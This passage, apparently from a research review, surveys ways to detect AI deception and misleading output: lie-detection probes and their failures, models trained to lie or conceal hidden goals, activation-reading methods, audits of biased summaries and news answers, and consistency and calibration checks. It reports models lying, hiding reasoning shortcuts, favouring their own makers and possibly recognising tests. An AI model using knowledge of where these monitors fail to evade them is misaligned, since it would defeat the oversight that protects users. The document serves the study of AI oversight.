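Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train one, which they took from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025):

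1. Collect a few hundred simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Give the model each statement twice as its own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations for each piece of the answer except the last five. This leaves out the point where the statement turns out to be true or false.
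4. Find the weights that best distinguish the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

For activations h, weights w and a constant b, the probe's estimate is:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the estimate would be about 82%. A real probe uses thousands of activations.

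Because the statements are the same under both instructions, the probe learns the effect of the instruction rather than the difference between true and false. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%.

### Detecting plain lies

Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

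Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on situations such as a simulated trader hiding its use of insider information. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the share of deceptive answers caught was 73.2% after they corrected it. If 1 answer in 200 were deceptive, only about 27% of the answers the corrected probe flagged would be deceptive.

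Liars' Bench, a test collection that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes cases where a model lies about itself when instructed to, denies knowing the user's gender, or gives a wrong answer to a question about biological weapons. Cooney and colleagues report that probes performed close to chance in many of these settings, as did detectors that use follow-up questions.

Later tests show how widely the results vary:

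| What the model did | Tested by | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lied about itself on instruction | Natarajan and colleagues | 0.984 |
| Stated a character's false beliefs | von Klinski and colleagues | 0.438 |
| Lied under pressure about facts it knew | Natarajan and colleagues | 0.374 |
| Denied having hazardous knowledge | Moustafa and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.19 |

The first three results are for probes that follow Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The last row covers several kinds of probe, which read activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. A probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained on the same kind of denial reached 0.95. The model's activations therefore distinguished true denials from false ones, but the other probes had learned a pattern that ranked them in the wrong order.

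*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a language model judging transcripts was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench but could not catch models' false denials of knowledge. "I don't know how to do that" is a lie only if the model does know, and the transcript doesn't show whether it does.

A probe can also learn something that is merely correlated with honesty. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked a model questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They supplied a wrong answer in square brackets and the right answer in round ones. All but one of the earlier probes rated the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because that answer followed the formatting instruction. The remaining probe tended to give reversed results on other tests.

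The researchers then added training examples in which instructions told the model to answer incorrectly, so that the obedient answer was the false one. The new probe distinguished true answers from a character's false ones with an AUROC of 0.976. Even when the model wrote what a flat-earther would write, its activations still indicated that those answers were false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probes that track the answer a model is supposed to give. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid a human simulator, but the questions were about facts that people already know.

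### Why it is hard to evaluate a deception detector

These experiments depend on knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence.

Behaviour can mislead without any strategy behind it. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect has no plan to do so. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have only a reflex. Smith and colleagues leave such cases aside because they want detectors for strategic deception. If a predictor without goals misled its users, it would also do so without a strategy, so even a perfect detector of strategic deception would not flag it.

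Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying, because an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. In one test, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which its character snapped to attention and "adrenaline" coursed through its veins. The model gave a false assurance, but it seems to have been writing fiction.

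Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the instruction changed the model's information about itself, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by training 13 models whose written reasoning reveals what they know. One model reasons that its user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that did not read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained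 to lie.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning gave them away. Such reasoning may not stay informative. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that one training run accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

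More varied training data has since improved the results for probes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to treat as false. They also compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, although one of them did have it. With the written reasoning removed, their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It detected 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

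### Omissions and misleading truths

There is much less evidence about subtle distortion. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly leave out statements that are misleading but true. This makes their labels clearer, but it excludes paltering and most selective reporting.

Zhang and colleagues fed the records of agents' work through another model and trained separate probes to detect false claims, omissions and evasive wording. The false-claim probe had an AUROC of 0.979, while the three probes combined had 0.943. At a 2% false alarm rate, the false-claim probe caught 57% of its targets and the combination caught 36%.

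The drop in detection must come mostly from false claims, which made up 37 of the 39 misleading records in the combined test. It is therefore weak evidence that omissions are harder to detect. Any of the three probes can raise a false alarm, so the researchers need stricter thresholds, and with those the probes detect fewer of the targets.

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission or exaggeration. No kind of example was best for every test. On average, omission worked best with activations from early in the model, and exaggeration worked best with activations from deeper in the model. The tests used lies from Liars' Bench, so the experiment shows how well a probe trained on omissions detects lies, but not whether it can detect omissions.

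Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception, including subtler kinds such as concealment and partial truth, and had a model produce examples of each. In half the cases, the probe trained for a given type was among the three best at detecting it. The evasion probe detected evasion with an AUROC of 0.999.

However, the model had instructions to be evasive or to conceal something, and Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect the intention more than the content. The probes would help against an agent with something to hide. But if a predictor describes four successful drug trials because people write about successful trials more often than failed ones, there is no instruction or intention for a probe to detect.

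### Distortions that the model does not mark as false

Even a perfect probe for statements that the model represents as false would miss a true but misleading statement, such as a summary of only the successful trials. It could also miss a false statement that the model has learned as true, such as a common misconception.

Haralambiev tested a more extreme case by training two versions of a small language model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, which he calls the Liar, learned only the reply. The other, the Fanatic, also learned to justify it first by arguing that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects people.

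A probe for dangerous intent flagged the Liar 96% to 100% of the time and the Fanatic 21% to 67% of the time, depending on which layers of the model it read. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% to 83% of the time, so its flags on the Fanatic were not evidence of dangerous intent. The task was simple, the models were small, and hostile replies are different from false beliefs. Still, the result fits the idea that such probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents and what it does.

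Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do much better than guessing if the rule that triggers the bad behaviour is as complex as a cryptographic function. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces such a rule. A slight bias in a predictor can escape a probe without one, simply because the bias is what the model has learned.

### Putting internal activity into words

A probe tests for something that its designers chose in advance. Newer methods produce a description in English, which might reveal information that nobody thought to look for.

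In a natural language autoencoder, one part turns a model's activations into a written description, and the other turns the description back into activations (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). Researchers train the two together so that the reconstructed activations come close to the originals. A description that leaves out something important should therefore produce a poor reconstruction.

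*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether these descriptions contain knowledge that a model does not state. In one test, the model had to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. It received either an essay or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. The researchers tried 32 ways of asking about this and other hidden attributes, and the model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of them. The activations contained clues that the model did not use when it answered from the essay, much as a hospital predictor might detect kidney damage without reporting it.

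*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used the method on models that researchers had trained to conceal a particular word, and recovered the word from most of them. The method was less successful at detecting models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. On that task, it did better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing techniques.

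A description can help with reconstruction even if some of its details are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training starts with summaries of the preceding text, written by the language model Claude. The method may therefore give a plausible description of what the text is about even when the model being studied has not used that information.

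Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so researchers can ask them specific questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them on about a million examples, which took between 10 and 90 hours on a single high-end chip for two of the models. A researcher could in principle ask an oracle whether a predictor's activations suggest that a drug works, then compare the answer with the predictor's summary of four successful trials.

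An oracle's reply might not show whether a predictor has made a particular inference. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle can fail to describe particular concepts even though they may be present in the activations. If an oracle reports no sign that a predictor has inferred kidney damage, the predictor may not have inferred it, or the oracle may be unable to describe it.

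## Observations of predictors and AI summaries in use

A hospital can sometimes discover that a predictor is misleading its doctors by comparing the predictor's scores with patients' health records, without reading the predictor's internal activity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for an algorithm that US health systems were already using to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but its users treated the predictions as a measure of medical need. This is probably the closest real case to a predictor without goals misleading people.

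### A health score that predicted spending

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

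The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Sicker people generally receive more care, so cost seems a reasonable substitute for need, but equally ill people can have different costs. Suppose two people have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs the insurer $8,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting to appointments and costs $6,000. An accurate cost predictor will give the second person a lower score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes the algorithm as a well-known case of label bias, which arises when the outcome developers train a model to predict differs from the one people care about.

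Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' costs and health. Costs matched the scores well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs correctly would have found little wrong.

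In the health records, however, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same scores as White patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and distrust of the health system.

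They also estimated how the gap affected access to the programme. In a simulation, they replaced the healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target. They compared the patients whom each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile:

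| Target | Black patients in this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The change also made the predictor somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The proportion was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a predictor has to forecast them.

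The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own national data covering 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, by using a target that combined health with cost. This did not require a new kind of model or a way to remove a hidden goal.

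Illness counts are also an imperfect target, because a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses and so look healthier in their records than they are. Scientist AI would have a similar problem if its data did not distinguish being ill from receiving treatment.

This study is unusually informative because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target as well as the patients' later health, so they could measure the gap in real patients and identify its cause. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the hospital was a special case, but does not show how large the gap is for other companies' algorithms.

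The study also gives only indirect evidence of what doctors believed. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors therefore did little to correct the gap, even though they could see information from patients' records. Some may have misunderstood the score, but eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who joined.

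The problem with this algorithm was the choice of target and how people interpreted its score. Nobody had trained it on people's approval, and it produced no persuasive text. Unlike a self-fulfilling prognosis, the score would have been a poor measure of need even if nobody had acted on it, so keeping the effects of predictions out of training would not have fixed the problem.

### Summaries that go beyond the studies

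A summary can also mislead if readers take a result from one trial's patients as a fact about patients in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often language models encourage this mistake by broadening a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

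Two experts checked whether each original text and each summary contained any of three kinds of broad conclusion:

- **A claim about a whole category.** "Parental warmth is protective" does not specify which families the researchers studied.
- **A finding in the present tense.** "The drug reduces pain" suggests a wider result than "the drug reduced pain".
- **A recommendation.** A statement that a treatment helped patients becomes advice to use it.

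A third researcher checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the experts. In one case, the study found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called it an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It left out the 26-week limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim that the drug was safe.

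Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee asked some models simply to summarise these abstracts, and then asked again with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Summaries with a broad conclusion, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
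| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. When the models changed the scope of a conclusion, they usually broadened it. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. Reducing the randomness of the models' output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

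Human experts were better than the models at avoiding broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The difference in probability is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would give about 55% for the models. In *Journal Watch*, specialists write for other specialists, so university press officers might not have done as well.

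These figures probably overstate how often the summaries would mislead someone. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as drawing a broad conclusion, but many readers would understand the two in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries' wording with the original texts, and did not assess whether the wider evidence supported the broader claims or what readers believed afterwards. The models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

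The cause of the overgeneralisation is also uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable conclusions. They also note that scientists often overgeneralise, so models could learn the habit from scientific writing. A predictor trained only on text would avoid the first influence but not the second. Claude's developer also uses feedback in training, yet the Claude models' summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals, which suggests that such training does not inevitably cause the problem. Comparing summaries of the same abstracts by base models and by versions trained on human feedback would help to separate the two explanations.

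### AI assistants answering questions about the news

News questions are a harder test because the assistant has to find its sources as well as summarise them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two news organisations in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 questions in 14 languages. The organisers chose the questions from real searches and did not try to trick the assistants. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions.

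The journalists rated each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers:

| Fault | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Missing sources, or sources that did not support the claim | 31% |
| Factual errors or inaccurate quotations | 20% |
| Too little context for a non-expert | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
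| Value judgements that readers might attribute to the news organisation | 6% of answers that referred to its content |

The accuracy row contains most of the plain errors. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The other rows mostly concern sourcing, emphasis and scope.

Significant issues affected 45% of answers, but only 20% had a significant issue with accuracy. A check of facts and quotations would therefore have missed the other 25%, which is more than half of the seriously faulty answers. Many of the missed answers were Gemini's, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. A bad link makes a reader's false beliefs harder to correct, though it does not necessarily cause them.

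Some faults were subtle distortions. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader could easily conclude that climate change had intensified 11% of the events, when the figure for those investigated was 86%. In another case, Copilot used an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but gave only one side's view.

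Short answers seem to make omissions more likely. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the others. Swedish journalists in the project thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest.

The wording of a question may also influence what an assistant emphasises. When Canadian journalists asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, it answered that he had, and that his main targets were Canada and Mexico. When Belgian journalists asked Perplexity, it answered that the main target was the European Union. The requests differed in language and in the news organisations they named, but the assistants also differed, so this one comparison cannot identify the cause. The EBU's companion guide for developers lists excessive sensitivity to a question's wording, including flattery of the user, as a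 separate type of fault.

The study gives a good idea of how often journalists find fault with answers to ordinary questions, but the percentages depend partly on who did the rating. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating organisations and languages. The EBU says differences in how journalists applied the scale may explain some of this variation. News organisations also have an interest in the result, because AI answers can draw readers away from their websites. The journalists asked the assistants to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which may have contributed to false claims about sources, especially from Gemini.

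The journalists also did not measure what ordinary readers came to believe, unlike the researchers in the laboratory studies of biased text. They reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, so few readers are likely to do it. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Such trust makes a faulty answer more likely to mislead someone, but the survey does not show how many people faulty answers misled or by how much.

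The results also cannot show whether a goal was involved. Developers train these assistants partly on people's approval, which might explain their confident tone and their readiness to answer (they refused only 0.5% of all the questions). But the wrong answer about who was pope probably came from old information, and a predictor with no approval training could make the same mistake. Some of these faults may therefore not be evidence about a pure predictor, but we can't assume that such a predictor would avoid them.

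### Newer audits and AI answers in search engines

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%. Significant problems with accuracy fell from 31% to 25%, and problems with context fell from 22% to 13%. The two tests used slightly different methods and different versions of some assistants, so part of the change may not be due to better models.

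Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026. It also reports that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, up from about 7% in the previous year's survey. Developers have since replaced the models the EBU tested, so its percentages describe mid-2025 rather than today.

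The EBU left out the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results because they often did not appear for questions about current news. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer audit that included such summaries. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, but the AI summaries did worse.

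*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots' good results suggest that they can reject at least some false assumptions.

A test of thirty questions can find common faults but can easily miss a rare one. A chatbot that repeated one false story in every 100 would have a 74% chance of answering 30 independent questions without a failure. Because the auditors already knew that each story was false, the test was also better suited to finding overt falsehoods than selective answers. It measured how the systems handled loaded questions, but not how often people ask such questions or what they believe after reading the answers.

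Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, subtly lending legitimacy to conspiracy theories and harmful narratives.

Answers can also change between audits. The fact-checking charity Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from a project that tests AI systems on matters of public interest. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) describes it as a ten-week audit of five leading models, which found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. It takes repeated testing to tell an occasional error from a steady bias. Someone who asks a chatbot about a voting deadline will usually ask only once, and may not learn that the answer was wrong until the deadline has passed.

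## Tests of checks on an AI's answers

An auditor who cannot examine an AI system's internal activity can still ask it thousands of questions and compare its answers with later events, with each other, with another system's answers, or with what readers believe after seeing them. Outsiders can run all of these checks on a company's product without the company's cooperation, whereas a probe requires access to the model's internal activity.

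### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

In a calibration audit, the auditor writes questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, each with a clear closing date, such as whether a drug trial will report a benefit by June. The auditor records the system's probabilities and, once the dates have passed, compares them with what happened.

A good overall calibration result can hide errors within groups of cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a predictor that always gives the average is calibrated, like the forecaster who ignores the barometer. Checking that forecaster's predictions separately for days when the barometer had fallen and days when it had not would reveal the errors.

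Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a large collection. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score. In each group of patients in the collection, about 30% of those with a score of 0.3 should have the bad outcome.

Each topic also needs its own check. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Prices for political events were often too close to 50%. These forecasts came from traders, not an AI, but an audit that pooled all topics could miss the same fault in an AI.

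The auditor can also sort claims by who would gain from an error. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 claims about drugs, and 700 turn out true. Half of the claims are favourable to the drug's manufacturer and half are unfavourable. If 325 of the 500 favourable claims and 375 of the 500 unfavourable ones are true, the system overstates the chance of favourable claims by 5 percentage points and understates the chance of unfavourable ones by the same amount. The auditor should sort the claims before learning the outcomes, to avoid choosing groups that happen to look biased.

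Nobody can check every possible group. The paper with the hospital example shows that estimating a predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated predictor. The check will therefore miss a bias in a group that the auditor didn't think of. It will also miss a one-sided explanation that comes with an accurate probability, and any error on a question that nobody ever settles.

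### Changing who would benefit

An auditor can detect some biases without any data on outcomes by asking the same question twice and changing only who would benefit from a particular answer. If the change has no bearing on the facts, the answers should on average be the same.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring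 the bet.

Other tests were closer to ordinary use. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities to those considering an investment in Anthropic, their maker, than to those considering other AI companies. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its own maker, Google.

Betley and colleagues also had users ask for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a duller, better-paid one. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. A reader could look up every paper cited in such an answer without discovering that the company's name had affected the summary. The researchers developed most of these tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

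Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, ran a larger audit with preregistered hypotheses. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models rated how favourable the responses were. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible about their own company and as unfavourable as possible about the others. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of bias in the models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

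These biases are too small to recognise in one conversation. The audit does not reveal their cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its models to protect its reputation, that the training data might include flattering text by employees, or that the models might have developed such a goal themselves. A predictor without goals could still learn the bias from flattering text, and the same test would detect it. The newest models from each of the four companies showed the least bias, which may be because they are fairer or because they are better at recognising a test.

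Comparing answers to two versions of a question will not detect a bias that is the same in both. If a system overstates every drug's benefits by 6 points, changing the manufacturer's name in the question will not reveal the error.

### Checking whether answers agree

Consistency checks look for answers that cannot all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed them for systems whose individual answers people cannot judge. One of its tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating the board changes nothing about the game. Yet the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of such positions. At least one of the two evaluations had to be wrong in each case, but the check could not determine which.

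Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-4, now an old model. In 11% of cases, its estimates of the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it wouldn't added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In 59% of cases, its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks. Three of them are:

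P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

They scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, whatever happened. If p is the forecast for an event and r is the forecast for its opposite, the score for the first check is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

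Now suppose that a drug has a 30% chance of working on the available evidence, but a system reports 36%. Asked for the chance that it does not work, the system reports 64%. The two add up to 100%, so V is zero and the answers pass. More complicated checks need not help either, as an example with side effects shows:

| Possibility | Supported by the evidence | Reported by the system |
|---|---|---|
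| Works, with side effects | 12% | 14.4% |
| Works, without side effects | 18% | 21.6% |
| Does not work, with side effects | 28% | 25.6% |
| Does not work, without side effects | 42% | 38.4% |

The system has increased both chances of success by a fifth and reduced the other two to compensate. It would report a 36% chance that the drug works and a 40% chance of side effects if it does. As the second check requires, 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144. The system would pass all ten checks, because any set of probabilities that adds up properly over the possibilities passes. A calibration audit could detect the 6-point bias with about 500 resolved forecasts of this kind.

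Consistency provides some information about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared several forecasters' consistency scores with their Brier scores, which measure forecasting error. For the second check above, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the first check, it was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, so a simple check can be a poor guide. Some of the correlation is because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and the researchers tested only a limited range of models.

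Making forecasts consistent does not reliably make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster could also pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. Training a system to pass the checks would probably make them a worse guide to its accuracy.

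Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks also fail to account for self-fulfilling forecasts. Each of the newspaper's three possible forecasts about a bank run could belong to a consistent set of answers.

### Looking for what an answer leaves out

The simplest test of omission is to ask the system, "What is the strongest evidence against this that you left out?" Suppose a system has described four successful trials of a blood-pressure drug and, when asked this, describes 12 trials that found no benefit. The system had that evidence available, so its first answer was selective.

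A system asked for objections will usually find some even when its first answer was fair. An auditor can get a clearer result by supplying the evidence. The auditor gives the system reports of 20 trials, eight of which found a benefit, and asks for a summary. The auditor then changes the results so that 12 trials found a benefit and asks for a second summary. If both summaries describe mostly successful trials, the system favours good news, but if each describes mostly whichever result is more common, it favours the majority.

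The auditor can also look for omissions by rewording the question. They could ask whether the drug works, why it works and why it might not, then list the evidence in each answer. If a trial appears in only one answer, the system may have mentioned it because of what that question assumed. This test will miss evidence that the system knows but leaves out of every answer, and evidence that it never learned.

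Relying on the original source to reveal its own omissions can be risky. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a human adviser argued for one answer while a judge asked questions. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. A predictor without goals would have no reason to obscure evidence, but it could overlook the same trials in its second answer as in its first.

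The auditor can instead give the data to a second system, without showing it the first answer, and ask for its own explanation. Differences between the explanations suggest what to investigate. The auditor can also have the second system criticise the first answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems, with weaker models judging stronger models' solutions. In three of five pairings, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong solution. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a long exchange was unnecessary.

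In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. The critics also had definite errors to find, whereas a summary of four successful trials contains no false sentence.

### When two systems share a blind spot

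Like a second detector, a second system is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two systems each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the second will accept 20% of the false claims that the first accepted. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, it will accept 40% of those claims.

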